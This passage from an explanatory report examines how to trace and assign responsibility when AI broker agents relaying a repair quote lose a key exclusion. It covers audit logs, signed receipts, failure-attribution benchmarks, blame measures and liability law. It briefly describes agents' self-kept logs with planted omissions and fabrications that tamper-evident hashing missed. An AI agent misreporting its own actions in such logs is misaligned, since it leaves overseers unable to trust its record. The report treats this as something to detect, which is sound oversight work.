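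The time field needs more than a clock reading, because clocks in different organisations show different times. In MPAC, the coordination protocol from Qian and colleagues, each committed change, conflict report and resolution also carries a marker showing which earlier messages it was based on. Suppose the contractor sends a correction as message 14. If the marker on the approval from Ben's agent stops at message 13, the agent approved without taking the correction into account, whatever time its clock showed.

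Existing proposals record less. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a design for agents from different organisations in which each entry records the requesting agent, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the tool's inputs. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) finds that the seven minimum audit fields in AIMS, an IETF working-group draft on agent authorisation, include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. With only those fields, an auditor could learn that the broker sent an e-mail, but not to whom.

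The nine fields cover only a handoff, so if Ana asks why the platform picked this contractor, the record would also need to include the alternatives. Cranefield and Oren want an agent to record the relevant circumstances of each decision, the options it considered, its reasons for choosing one and the results. They concede that nobody can prove in advance which details will be relevant, so organisations may have to set rules for what the record must contain.

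### What a signature proves

An organisation signs a record by using a secret key to compute a mark that anyone can check with the matching public key. The signature shows that the signer committed to the record's accuracy, but only while nobody else has the secret key. Reid and colleagues point out that it does not prove that the recorded action happened.

| Signed item | What the signature shows | What it leaves open |
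|---|---|---|
| Contractor's quote | The contractor committed to this text | Whether the text lists every exclusion |
| Platform's handoff record | The platform claims to have sent this summary | Whether the summary is faithful to the quote |
| Acknowledgement by Ben's agent | The agent confirmed receiving this text | Whether anyone read or understood it |
| Approval by Ben's agent | The agent approved $7,400 | Whether Ben had authorised it, and whether it was sensible |

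A signature is still useful on a false record. If the platform signs a summary in March and produces a different one in June, Ben can show that the platform changed its account of what happened.

The authority field needs separate confirmation. In an example Zhao constructed for teaching, a company says a person approves every external e-mail its agent sends. For one e-mail, the agent's log contains a confirmation that a user apparently clicked in the chat window, but the authorisation server has no matching grant. If the server's log is complete, that e-mail disproves the company's claim, because only the agent's own interface recorded the click. Likewise, grant 17 should count as Ben's authority only if the server that issued it can confirm it.

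### Tamper-evident logs and what they miss

A hash chain makes later changes to a log visible. Each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is entry i, hᵢ is its hash, and H is the hash function. If the platform later edits entry 40, h₄₀ changes. Entry 41 then no longer matches, and neither does anything after it. Deleting an entry from the middle breaks the chain in the same way.

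Deleting the last few entries of the log doesn't break the hash chain, because the shorter chain is still valid. The platform could also rewrite entry 40, recompute every later hash and sign the result again. To expose such changes, someone else has to hold a checkpoint. If the platform sends Ben the latest hash every evening, it can't later rewrite that day's entries without producing a mismatch with the hash he holds.

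Neither method detects an event that the platform never logged. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the platform handled every quote properly. In the other, it handled those same quotes properly but mishandled one more and left it out of the log. The two logs are identical, so a check based only on the log must give the same result for both and cannot establish that the platform handled every quote properly. Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software exposed all 28.

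A complete audit therefore needs a second log, kept by a system other than the agent. In Zhao's example, the agent's signed log lists three e-mails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which every outgoing message must pass through, lists four. The agent might have sent the extra e-mail, or a person using the same account might have. Zhao would record the verdict on it as undecidable and state which record is missing, rather than treat the gap in the log as proof of guilt.

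When an agent hands off a request, the recipient is well placed to keep a second record. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service an agent contacts should sign a receipt for what it observed. The receipt contains the outcome, the time, and hashes of the request and the reply. The service encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log that independent witnesses also sign. A dishonest operator could not forge a receipt without the service's key.

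Receipts have gaps too. If the broker never forwards a quote, no service signs a receipt for it. The operator and the service can agree on a false receipt, and a missing acknowledgement may only mean that the reply got lost. Figuera also admits that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. The Observer piece makes a similar point about handoff records in general, since a record that traces a failure also assigns blame. It predicts that the businesses that carry the liability will demand these records, as insurers and buyers once demanded maintenance records from aviation. A letting platform can get receipts from its contractors more easily, because it can make signing them a condition of joining.

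Suppose the platform advertises that it passes on every exclusion. Under Zhao's method, the platform and the auditor must first agree on the exact policy, the period and quotes it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. One authenticated quote like Ben's is then enough to disprove the claim, but confirming it requires every quote from that period. If the platform's log has 300 quotes and the contractors' records have 304, the claim remains unconfirmed even if all 300 summaries are perfect.

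### Shared identities and common formats

The contractor may record the repair as "quote 881" and the platform may record it as "job 208". Unless both numbers appear in one record, or every message carries a common identifier, an investigator has to guess which entries match. Agents also need common identities, which the credentials used to grant authority can supply. Otherwise, as Reid and colleagues point out, a reconstructed trail can end at an agent that belongs to no participant.

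PROV, a family of standards from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides a vocabulary for provenance, the record of where information came from and what happened to it. It distinguishes entities, activities and agents. In the repair, the quote and the summary are entities, summarising is an activity, and the broker is an agent. PROV has standard terms for stating that the summary derives from the quote and that the broker acted on Ben's behalf. It does not verify that these statements are true, and it predates agents built on language models.

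OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises the data software emits about its own operation. It represents a task as a trace, a set of spans that each describe one timed operation, such as a call to a model. An identifier that travels with the request can link spans from several systems. With the project's conventions for agents, different companies would use the same names for the same steps.

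Those conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development", the earliest of three stages. Greptime (2026) lists several recent additions, including conventions for MCP, and in May found no public timetable for a stable version. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved this work to a separate repository in June and had made no official release from it by 21 August.

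According to OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, explaining a bad answer usually requires the actual prompt and reply, but standard conventions don't record these by default because they can be sensitive. A platform that relied on such defaults might record how long the broker took to write Ben's summary but not the summary itself.

| Standard | Possible use at a handoff | State |
|---|---|---|
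| W3C PROV | Stating which text came from which source, and who acted for whom | Finished in 2013 |
| OpenTelemetry's agent conventions | Common names for model calls, tool calls and agent steps | In development |
| AIMS (IETF) | Minimum audit fields in tamper-evident records | Working-group draft |
| SCITT (IETF) | Signed receipts in public logs | In progress, with no working-group draft for agents' tool calls when Figuera wrote in May 2026 |
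| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging for AI systems | Final draft, according to Zhao |

A platform doesn't have to wait for these, because it can already require the nine fields in its own contracts and translate them into a standard format later. But it can't by itself get another platform to use the same fields.

### Who may read the log

The full log of the repair contains Ana's asthma and Ben's $9,000 ceiling. If the platform gives everyone a copy, Ana and Ben lose the protection they used a broker to get. Cranefield and Oren mention this privacy problem for any agent that works on several parties' tasks at once, but do not resolve it. Even the names can be sensitive, since some platforms keep landlords and contractors from identifying each other.

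An independent auditor can read everything and report only the conclusion. Ben would learn that the broker received the exclusion and dropped it, but the report would not mention Ana's asthma. The auditor can also investigate questions nobody foresaw, such as whether the broker regularly favours landlords over tenants. But an audit is expensive for a small dispute. Eight hours at $200 an hour would cost $1,600, most of the $2,100 loss. The auditor could also leak secrets, and may be lenient with the platform if the platform pays for the audit.

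Selective disclosure lets the platform reveal one field and prove that it has not changed:

1. When the broker sends the summary, software adds a different random value to each field of the record and hashes each field separately.
2. The platform signs the list of hashes and gives it to Ben's agent.
3. If Ben asks what the broker received from the contractor, the platform reveals that field and its random value.
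4. Ben's software recomputes the hash and checks it against the list.

Without the random values, a contractor who obtained the hash of Ben's ceiling and knew the ceiling was between $7,000 and $11,000 could find it by hashing all 4,001 whole-dollar amounts and seeing which one matched. Selective disclosure takes little effort once it is running, but Ben has to know what to ask for, and the platform can refuse unless its terms say which fields he may see.

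Sealed records stay encrypted until a dispute. The platform could deposit a copy with an arbiter every day, locked so that opening it takes both the platform's key and the arbiter's. The platform can't quietly alter the deposited copy, but it can keep the record shut by refusing to use its key, so the arbiter needs a backup key or the power to treat a refusal as evidence. A lost key can also keep records shut. Figuera's receipts, for example, become unreadable if the owner loses the only key.

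| Method | Who sees private fields | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent auditor | The auditor | Patterns across many jobs, and serious losses | Cost, and dependence on the auditor |
| Selective disclosure | Whoever is entitled to each field | Routine questions about one message | Ben must know what to ask for |
| Sealed records | Nobody until a dispute, then the arbiter | Disputes in which both sides have secrets | Lost keys, or a refusal to open |

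The methods work best together. Ben should have a right to see the quote and the summary, since both concern a contract he pays for. If the contractor's name is confidential, the platform can replace it with a pseudonym and deposit the real name under seal, so that the contractor can still be traced if the platform closes. The reasons for the repair date can also stay sealed unless Ben or Ana challenges the date, and an auditor can check a sample of finished jobs. Each additional copy is another place Ana's details can leak from. Zhao therefore recommends that a second writer keep only the data the agreed check needs, with limits on who can access it and how long it is kept.

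### From a log to an account

These records supply only the first of the three phases of accountability, in which the actor gives information. Even that phase takes more than handing over files. Cranefield and Oren doubt that a person has the time or skill to analyse an agent's entire trace, so the actor has to produce a shorter account that the two sides can refine. That account can omit things, just as the broker did, so Ben needs the right to check it against the record. Reid and colleagues suggest testing whether records are usable by giving reviewers finished tasks and measuring how accurately and quickly they reconstruct what happened. A platform could run this test before any dispute.

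In the questioning phase, Ben would ask why the instructions called for a short summary without mentioning exclusions, and whether the broker would have kept the exclusion if they had mentioned them. The log contains the instructions but not the platform's reasons for them, so someone who knows those reasons has to answer the first question. Answering the what-if question requires running the same model again with different instructions, which is possible only if the platform has kept the configuration and can still use that version of the model. The platform also has to answer within a fixed time, and someone outside the platform has to decide whether the answer is good enough.

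Only a forum with power over the platform can impose consequences, such as a regulator, a court or an arbiter whose decisions the platform has agreed to accept. The Observer piece recommends a named person for each system, with the authority to change it or shut it down. That person can carry out the forum's decision. Cranefield and Oren note that a remedy may be right even if the actor followed every rule, as when a tribunal finds no fault with a contractor but still recommends new safety procedures. They also warn that each inquiry can add another layer of bureaucracy. For instance, if Ben's complaint led the platform to require human approval of every message the broker sends, the rule would delay thousands of harmless messages.

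## Tracing a failure and dividing responsibility for it

Ben knows from the handoff record that the broker lost the asbestos exclusion. The platform can accept this and still deny that its broker is to blame, because a clearer quote from the contractor or a check by Ben's own agent would also have prevented the loss.

Engineers have a similar problem when a group of agents fails at a task and the engineers need to know which agent to repair. Failure attribution means identifying which agent caused the failure, and at which step. Software can now do part of this work, but its answer depends on what counts as the cause.

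### Two definitions of the step that caused the failure

The repair went wrong in four steps:

1. The contractor's agent put the exclusion in a note to an attachment.
2. The broker left the exclusion out of its summary.
3. Ben's agent approved the price without opening the quote.
4. The crew started work and found asbestos.

One definition attributes a failure to the first decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting that step alone would have turned the failure into a success. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that several steps can meet this condition, and that benchmarks choose the earliest by convention. Steps 1, 2 and 3 all meet it here, so the convention attributes the failure to step 1, and therefore to the contractor's agent.

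Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable:

t* = the smallest t such that every possible continuation after step t fails

The broker could still have written a full summary after step 1, and Ben's agent could still have opened the quote after step 2. If nobody can cancel the work after approval, the failure becomes inevitable at step 3, and under this definition it traces to Ben's agent.

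Chen and colleagues also take the agents' roles into account. If a later agent has the job of catching an earlier mistake, they attribute the failure to the step where that agent misses it. For example, if one agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to notice, the failure belongs to the verifier. Ben's agent may not have had that job. If Ben set it up only to compare prices with his limit, nobody after the broker was supposed to look for exclusions, and under this rule the failure belongs to the broker's summary.

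The same four steps can therefore point to any of the three agents, even if everyone agrees on the facts. An engineer who owns all three can fix whichever is easiest. If three companies are in a dispute, the choice of definition could decide which one gets the blame.

Experts who read the same record also disagree. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three specialists mark every step that led to failure in 289 failed runs. The specialists differed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. One reason is that analysts have different ideas of how the agents should have done the task, such as whether to search the web first or write code first. The paper accepts several answers as valid, even when they name different agents, and ranks steps by how many specialists marked them. An engineer can start with the steps that everyone marked.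 In a dispute, though, a vote among specialists cannot establish which procedure Ben and the contractor had agreed to follow.

### How accurately software finds the step

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed runs, each labelled with the one agent and one step held responsible for the failure. The accompanying paper tests three ways of using a language model to identify that agent and step: reading the whole run at once, going through it step by step, and repeatedly narrowing the search to one half of the run. For the first method, Chen and colleagues cite accuracies of 51% to 54% for the agent and about 13% for the step.

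The Who&When runs record what each agent wrote but not what it was given to read. Chen and colleagues judge that this omission makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the cases. They built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs of three systems. It includes each agent's inputs, the settings, and software for rerunning the system.

Fuller records raised step accuracy from 17% with outputs alone to 30% with full traces. Leaving out only the inputs cut it to 19%, and leaving out only the description of the task, system and settings cut it to 23%. Letting the software rerun parts of the task added another three percentage points. The software had the correct answer to the original task in all these tests; without it, step accuracy with full traces was 26%.

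Early mistakes can be especially hard to find. In one of the three systems, Magentic-One, the software identified the step containing the mistake in 8% of cases when the mistake came in the first third of the run and 52% when it came in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that early mistakes often show no effect until much later. The contractor's obscure note is such a mistake, since nothing visibly went wrong until the crew was in the house.

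*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model trained for the task, with fewer than 10 million parameters. The model represents each step as a list of numbers, then adjusts that list using the steps before and after and the same agent's other actions. It then estimates the probability that each agent and each step is at fault. It picks the most likely agent and the most likely step separately, so it could pick the contractor's agent but a step that the broker took.

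ASCon did best on TracerTraj, a dataset similar to its training data, where its step accuracy was 63%. *AgenTracer*, which produced that dataset, labelled the failures by rerunning tasks with changes and by inserting faults. On Who&When, without further training, ASCon's step accuracy fell to 20%. It was more useful as an aid to another model. When Jiang and colleagues gave its predictions to DeepSeek V4 Pro, that model's step accuracy on Who&When rose from 22% to 43%.

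Even without special training, the newest models also do better than those of 2025. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on Who&When's short runs, which average nine steps, and its long runs, which average 29. The table combines these results with the earlier ones.

| Benchmark | Method | Right agent | Right step |
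|---|---|---:|---:|
| Who&When | 2025 method, whole run at once | 51–54% | about 13% |
| TraceElephant | Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant | Full traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant | Full traces and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| TracerTraj | ASCon | 81.0% | 63.3% |
| Who&When | ASCon | 45.7% | 20.1% |
| Who&When | DeepSeek V4 Pro with ASCon | 67.4% | 43.5% |
| Who&When, short runs | GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% |
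| Who&When, long runs | Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Who&When, long runs | Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% |

Picking a step at random would be right in roughly 11% of the short runs and 3% of the long ones, so the software clearly does better than chance. But the percentages for Zheng and colleagues' models are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long runs. The two Claude models differ in step accuracy by a single case.

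For seven small open models, Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the failing step from the numbers the model computes while reading a run. With Qwen 7B, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of short runs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. They conclude that the models contain information about the failure that doesn't appear in their answers. However, they trained the probe on labelled runs from the same benchmark, which may explain some of the gap. They also raised Qwen 7B's own accuracy to 30.2% by strengthening the link between the parts of the model that attend to the failing step and the parts that write the answer.

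### Whether an attribution can prove fault

None of these results would support a finding of fault in a dispute between organisations. Even the best model in Zheng and colleagues' test picked the wrong step in about 61% of cases on long runs. Higher accuracy would not be enough, because the benchmarks measure agreement with a label, not whether anyone broke a duty. The benchmark runs also come from systems built to complete a task together, and none involves a contractor with a commercial reason to leave something out of its log.

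Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that one cannot tell from reading a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or merely happened alongside it. They give an example from a safety benchmark, where the harmful text arrived in a response from an online service in 84.9% of the successful attacks they could classify. But 84.6% of all the classified tasks delivered the text that way, so the figure does not show that such responses are especially dangerous. Similarly, finding a broker in 85% of failed repairs would be little evidence that the broker caused them if it handled 85% of all repairs.

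To trace a failure, an investigator can restore an agent to its state just before the disputed step, change one thing in the history it reads, and let it continue. The investigator then compares the result with runs in which nothing was changed.

Ben could use a similar test to check whether the platform's instructions caused the omission. Suppose the broker summarises his quote 100 times with the original instructions and drops the exclusion 80 times. It then does another 100 summaries with an added instruction to list exclusions, and drops the exclusion 10 times. At most 10 of the original 80 failures would have happened anyway, so the added instruction would have prevented at least 70, or about 88%. This test gives much better evidence than a language model's assessment of the log, although it covers only one of the three omissions.

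The restored state has to match the original, which is easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system whose tools failed at random, and made five copies of each. The five copies always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. Restoring that position removed the differences.

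This experiment used fixed rules instead of a language model, and the final task results never changed, so it does not show how much such errors would matter for a broker. Even so, it shows that an expert could rerun a case five times, get the same answer each time, and still be testing the wrong situation. The expert should therefore also compare an unchanged rerun with the original log. Exact repetition may be impossible with a model that another company hosts, and the parties would then have to compare results over many runs.

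Researchers can avoid uncertain labels by creating the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and then inserts an error, which gives 12,326 failures with known causes. This makes it a better test of whether software can find a single mistake, but the loss in the repair case required three mistakes.

### Measuring the difference each act made

In 2004, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure that can apply to several causes at once. It gives each act a degree of responsibility of

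1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the act makes the difference between the outcome and its absence. Their example is an election with 11 voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one supporter could have changed the result, so k is 0 and each supporter scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five supporters would have to switch before a sixth could change the result. Here k is 5, and each supporter scores 1/6.

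In the repair, correcting any one of the three omissions would have been enough to prevent the loss, so the contractor's agent, the broker and Ben's agent each score 1.

Now suppose the contractor's scheduling agent also sends the crew on a day when the house is locked. Either the missing exclusion or the wrong date alone would leave the crew idle. Correcting the summary makes no difference unless someone also corrects the date, so k is 1. The broker's omission and the scheduling mistake each score 1/2.

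The score measures a causal connection, which can exist without fault. For example, the crew's decision to stop also scores 1 for the idle time, although it was the right decision.

Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, by averaging a party's responsibility score over the situations that party thought possible. If the platform thought there was a 90% chance that Ben's agent would open the original quote, the omission would cause no loss and score 0 in those cases, and would score 1 in the other 10%. The platform's degree of blame would be 0.1.

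This calculation favours a platform that never checked its belief. A fairer version would replace that belief with what reasonable testing would have shown. If tests would have shown that only 30% of approval agents open the original, the degree of blame rises to 0.7.

Researchers have also developed measures of responsibility for agents that plan together. *Measuring Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2024), for example, bases its measures on another account of causal responsibility. *Responsibility of AI Systems*, an overview of the field, points out that formal models of this kind can be used before anything goes wrong as well as afterwards. A platform could use one before launch to look for steps where a single mistake would be enough to cause a loss.

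### Dividing the $2,100

Responsibility scores need not add up to 1, so they can't be used directly to divide a loss. The scores for the three omissions in the repair add up to 3, so charging each party its score times the $2,100 loss would collect $6,300. In the 11–0 election, the scores add up to 11/6.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, can also divide a loss among the faults that caused it. An investigator lists the faults in every possible order, assigns the whole loss in each order to the fault whose addition makes the loss occur, and averages each fault's amounts across all the orders. The resulting shares always add up to the total loss.

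Three faults can be ordered in six ways. The repair loss required all three, so in each order it occurs only when the last fault is added. Each fault comes last in two of the six orders, so its share is 2/6 × $2,100, or $700.

| Situation | Responsibility score of each fault | Sum of scores | Shapley share of $2,100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three faults, all needed (the repair) | 1 | 3 | $700 each |
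| Two faults, either one enough | 1/2 | 1 | $1,050 each |
| Three faults, any one enough | 1/3 | 1 | $700 each |

The Shapley shares are the same in the top and bottom rows, but the responsibility scores differ because any party could have prevented the loss alone in the repair (top row). In the bottom row, no party could have, since two other faults would still have caused it.

An equal division also depends on whether it counts organisations or faults. The platform's broker left out the exclusion, and the platform also failed to attach the original quote. If attaching the quote would have prevented the loss, there are four faults at $525 each, and the platform pays $1,050 for its two instead of $700. The platform would therefore prefer to count organisations, and the contractor faults.

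The formula also doesn't account for how serious each fault was. The contractor, which disclosed the exclusion, though obscurely, would pay the same $700 as the platform whose broker removed it. A court or arbiter would consider duties, promises and the burden of taking care before dividing the money.

### Whether responsibility can go missing

Some writers argue that when enough people and machines contribute to a harm, nobody may be responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this problem of many hands in 1980, and Helen Nissenbaum extended it from government to software in 1996. A column on AIhub argues that autonomous AI can create a similar "accountability vacuum" because no single actor controls the whole chain of causes, agents act too fast for people to intervene, and existing legal and ethical norms don't fit the agents' failures.

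The repair does involve many hands, but each could have prevented the loss, so none made too small a contribution to matter. The many-hands argument is more convincing when it concerns knowledge. The contractor knew about the exclusion but not the summary. The platform held both texts, but nobody there had read them. Ben had seen neither text.

The speed of the approval is a weaker excuse. Ben's agent approved the quote within a minute of receiving the summary, so nobody had time to step in. But Ben chose automatic approval, and the platform chose to send his agent a summary without the original. Either could have arranged a pause for expensive jobs.

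The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. When a machine's behaviour comes from what it has learned, the maker and operator may be unable to do either, and blaming them would then be unfair.

The platform could have tested how often its broker drops conditions, even though it could not have predicted that the broker would drop this exclusion from this quote. If it found one lost condition in every 50 summaries and sent 10,000 summaries a year, it could expect about 200 lost conditions a year without knowing which quotes they would affect. Matthias's argument is stronger for a type of failure that no reasonable test would have revealed. The platform might not deserve blame for such a failure, but it would still have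 to explain it and prevent a repeat.

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees use the term responsibility void for an outcome that a group causes although no individual member is morally responsible for it. They study committees, but a variant of the repair case could produce something similar. Suppose the contractor expects the broker to pass on every attachment, the platform expects approval agents to open the original quote because nearly all of them do, and Ben expects a summary to mention exclusions. Each expectation is reasonable and each party acts sensibly on it, but the exclusion still gets lost.

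One reply is that the people who designed and deployed the arrangement are still answerable for it. The platform deals with both Ben and the contractor, writes the terms for both, and decides how quotes reach Ben's agent. Only the platform could have discovered that their expectations conflicted. Even if no single step was careless, the platform can explain why it never compared those expectations, and it can change the arrangement.

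The platform can also be responsible as an organisation when no employee deserves much blame. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* argues this from Britain's infected blood scandal, in which patients received contaminated blood products. Each official's culpability may have been very small, while the British state as a whole was fully culpable. The essay extends this to groups that combine people and AI agents, provided they have humans in the right places. On a letting platform, one of those humans would be the person who can change the broker's instructions.

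Putting a human in a position with little control over a system can make matters worse, because that person may take the blame when the system fails. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

Suppose the platform hires someone to approve 400 summaries in an eight-hour day. That leaves 72 seconds to read each summary, the quote and any attachments. When the reviewer misses an exclusion, everyone else can blame the reviewer for approving the summary. Chen and colleagues' rule would also attribute the failure to the reviewer, whose job was to catch the mistake. That attribution helps an engineer find a check that isn't working, but blaming the reviewer would be unfair because the platform set the workload.

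The reply that designers remain answerable is weakest when nobody designed the whole arrangement. For example, the contractor's agent and Ben's agent might find each other through an open registry, with an independent summarising service passing messages between them. Ben could still ask each owner why its agent had permission to act on terms it hadn't checked, but no one would have had the job of making sure the three agents' expectations matched.

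## Who is liable when a broker causes harm

The contractor, the platform and Ben each contributed to the loss of the exclusion, but that alone does not make any of them liable. A party is usually liable only if it broke a duty it owed to the person who lost out. Estate agents and others who act for both sides of a deal have well-established duties of this kind, which a court could use as a model for the duties of a platform that runs a broker.

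### One agent for two sides

US judges often rely on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's non-binding summary of case law. Under section 8.03, an agent may not act for an adverse party in a transaction connected with its work for a principal, unless the principal consents under section 8.06. The agent must seek consent in good faith and disclose the material facts, and the consent must cover either a specific transaction or a type of transaction the principal could expect. An agent for both sides must also tell each principal that it acts for the other, disclose whatever would reasonably affect that principal's judgement, and deal fairly with both.

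Sections 3.14 to 3.16 describe two ways an agent can have several principals. Coprincipals appoint the agent together, as Ana and Ben arguably do when both ask the platform to get the house repaired. A subagent works for another agent and for that agent's principal. If the platform hires a second company to collect quotes, the platform is responsible to Ben for that company's conduct.

Ana and Ben want the same repair but become adverse parties when they argue about the date. A line in the platform's terms saying it "may act for other users" would probably not be enough for consent, because it leaves out facts that matter to Ana, such as who pays the commission and whose wishes take priority.

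The duty to disclose can conflict with a promise of confidentiality. Under a comment to section 392 of the Restatement's previous edition, an agent that openly acts for two principals must not pass on what one of them said in confidence, such as the price they would accept, and must stop advising if it cannot advise fairly without revealing the secret. The platform may therefore hide Ben's $9,000 ceiling from the contractor. If it can't advise Ben fairly on the date without mentioning Ana's asthma, it should leave the date to a mediator. The asbestos exclusion creates no such conflict, because the contractor wanted Ben to know about it.

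Some US states have special rules for estate agents. In California, an agent for both sides needs the seller's express permission to tell the buyer that the seller would take less. Florida bans dual agency in home sales and presumes that a licensed agent is a "transaction broker", who owes neither side full loyalty but must deal honestly, use skill and care, and present all offers promptly. Most platforms would probably prefer that role. These statutes don't cover house repairs, but if a broker dropped an exclusion that a careful one would have kept, it would fall short of even Florida's lighter standard.

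The platform owes these duties only if it is an agent, which requires it to act on someone's behalf and under that person's control. Calling itself a mere marketplace in its terms doesn't settle whether it is an agent. A website that only lists contractors is not Ben's agent, but a platform that selects the contractor, requests the quote and rewrites it for him looks much more like one.

### When the platform's knowledge counts as Ben's

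Under section 5.03, a fact an agent knows generally counts as known to its principal if the fact is material to the agent's duties. The broker received the quote and its attachment. If the platform was Ben's agent for collecting quotes, Ben counts as having notice of the exclusion, even though he never saw it. He then can't argue to the contractor that he thought the $7,400 included asbestos removal.

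This rule applies only between Ben and the contractor, so Ben can still claim against the platform for failing to tell him. The contractor's best defence is therefore to show that the platform was working for Ben, while the platform would prefer a finding that it was working for nobody.

The rule doesn't cover facts that the agent owes someone else a duty to keep secret, so Ben doesn't count as knowing about Ana's asthma just because the platform does. Section 5.04 adds an exception for an agent that acts against its principal solely for its own purposes or another person's, for instance by hiding the exclusion to collect a commission. Even then, Ben would count as knowing if that were necessary to protect a contractor who had dealt with him in good faith.

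### Two kinds of regulated relay

Credit bureaus also pass on one party's statements to another, and the US Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates how they do it. Banks and other "furnishers" send a bureau information about consumers, and the bureau sells reports to lenders, landlords and employers. The bureau must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". Many courts treat an entry as inaccurate if it is literally true but seriously misleading, as a $7,400 quote is without its exclusion.

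The Act gives the person in the report a way to correct it:

1. The consumer disputes an entry with the bureau.
2. The bureau notifies the furnisher within five business days, and the furnisher has to investigate too.
3. The bureau completes its own free investigation, normally within 30 days.
4. It corrects or deletes whatever is wrong or cannot be verified.
5. If the dispute remains, the consumer can add a short statement to the file.

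A consumer can recover actual losses from a careless bureau. If the violation was wilful, the consumer can recover damages of $100 to $1,000 without proving a loss.

The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 instead requires intermediaries that connect data holders with data users to stay neutral. They must run the service through a separate legal entity, keep a log, and not use the data for their own purposes. They must pass data on in the format they received it, and may convert it only for limited reasons, such as making systems compatible or meeting a user's request. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these rules into another law and loosening them, so operators have to check which version is in force.

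| Rules | Main duties | Could they bind the letting platform? |
|---|---|---|
| US agency law | Consent, disclosure and fair dealing | Yes, if it acts on behalf of Ana or Ben |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Accuracy and a procedure for disputes | Not for repair quotes, but probably if it sells landlords reports on tenants |
| Data Governance Act | Neutrality, unchanged format and a log | Probably not for repairs, but possibly if it arranges the sharing of data |

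The platform could adopt the most useful parts voluntarily. If its terms promised Ana and Ben a correction within 30 days, they could enforce that promise as a contract.

### The software is a tool, and its operator answers

None of these duties binds the broker itself. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, explains that the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. It adds that under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form a binding contract even if no human reviews it. Ben's approval therefore probably commits him to the job, but it doesn't settle whether the price includes the asbestos.

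The best-known case on a company's responsibility for its software is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. A chatbot on the airline's website told a passenger they could claim a bereavement discount after buying the ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

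The tribunal also held that the passenger had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another. That would help Ben if the platform argued that he should have compared the summary with the quote. But the decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. The case also differs from Ben's because the chatbot was describing the airline's own policy, while the broker was relaying someone else's offer.

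Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through software that Workday supplies to employers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he alleges that its screening tools discriminated against him. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed him to argue that Workday was an "agent" of the employers because they had allegedly delegated screening applicants to it. She rejected his alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue age-discrimination claims together.

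Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated. Both interpret "agent" under anti-discrimination statutes, and they treat the company, not its software, as the possible agent. Still, *Mobley* suggests that a supplier can be directly liable if it takes over its customers' decisions. A platform that screened tenants for Ben would face a greater risk of this liability than one that asked for repair quotes.

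California's AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. When three companies' systems interact, the statute's wording would deny all three the defence, though Srinivasan objects that it does not specify which company loses it. The statute's real gap is that it does not divide the loss between them.

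### Agency, negligence and misstatement

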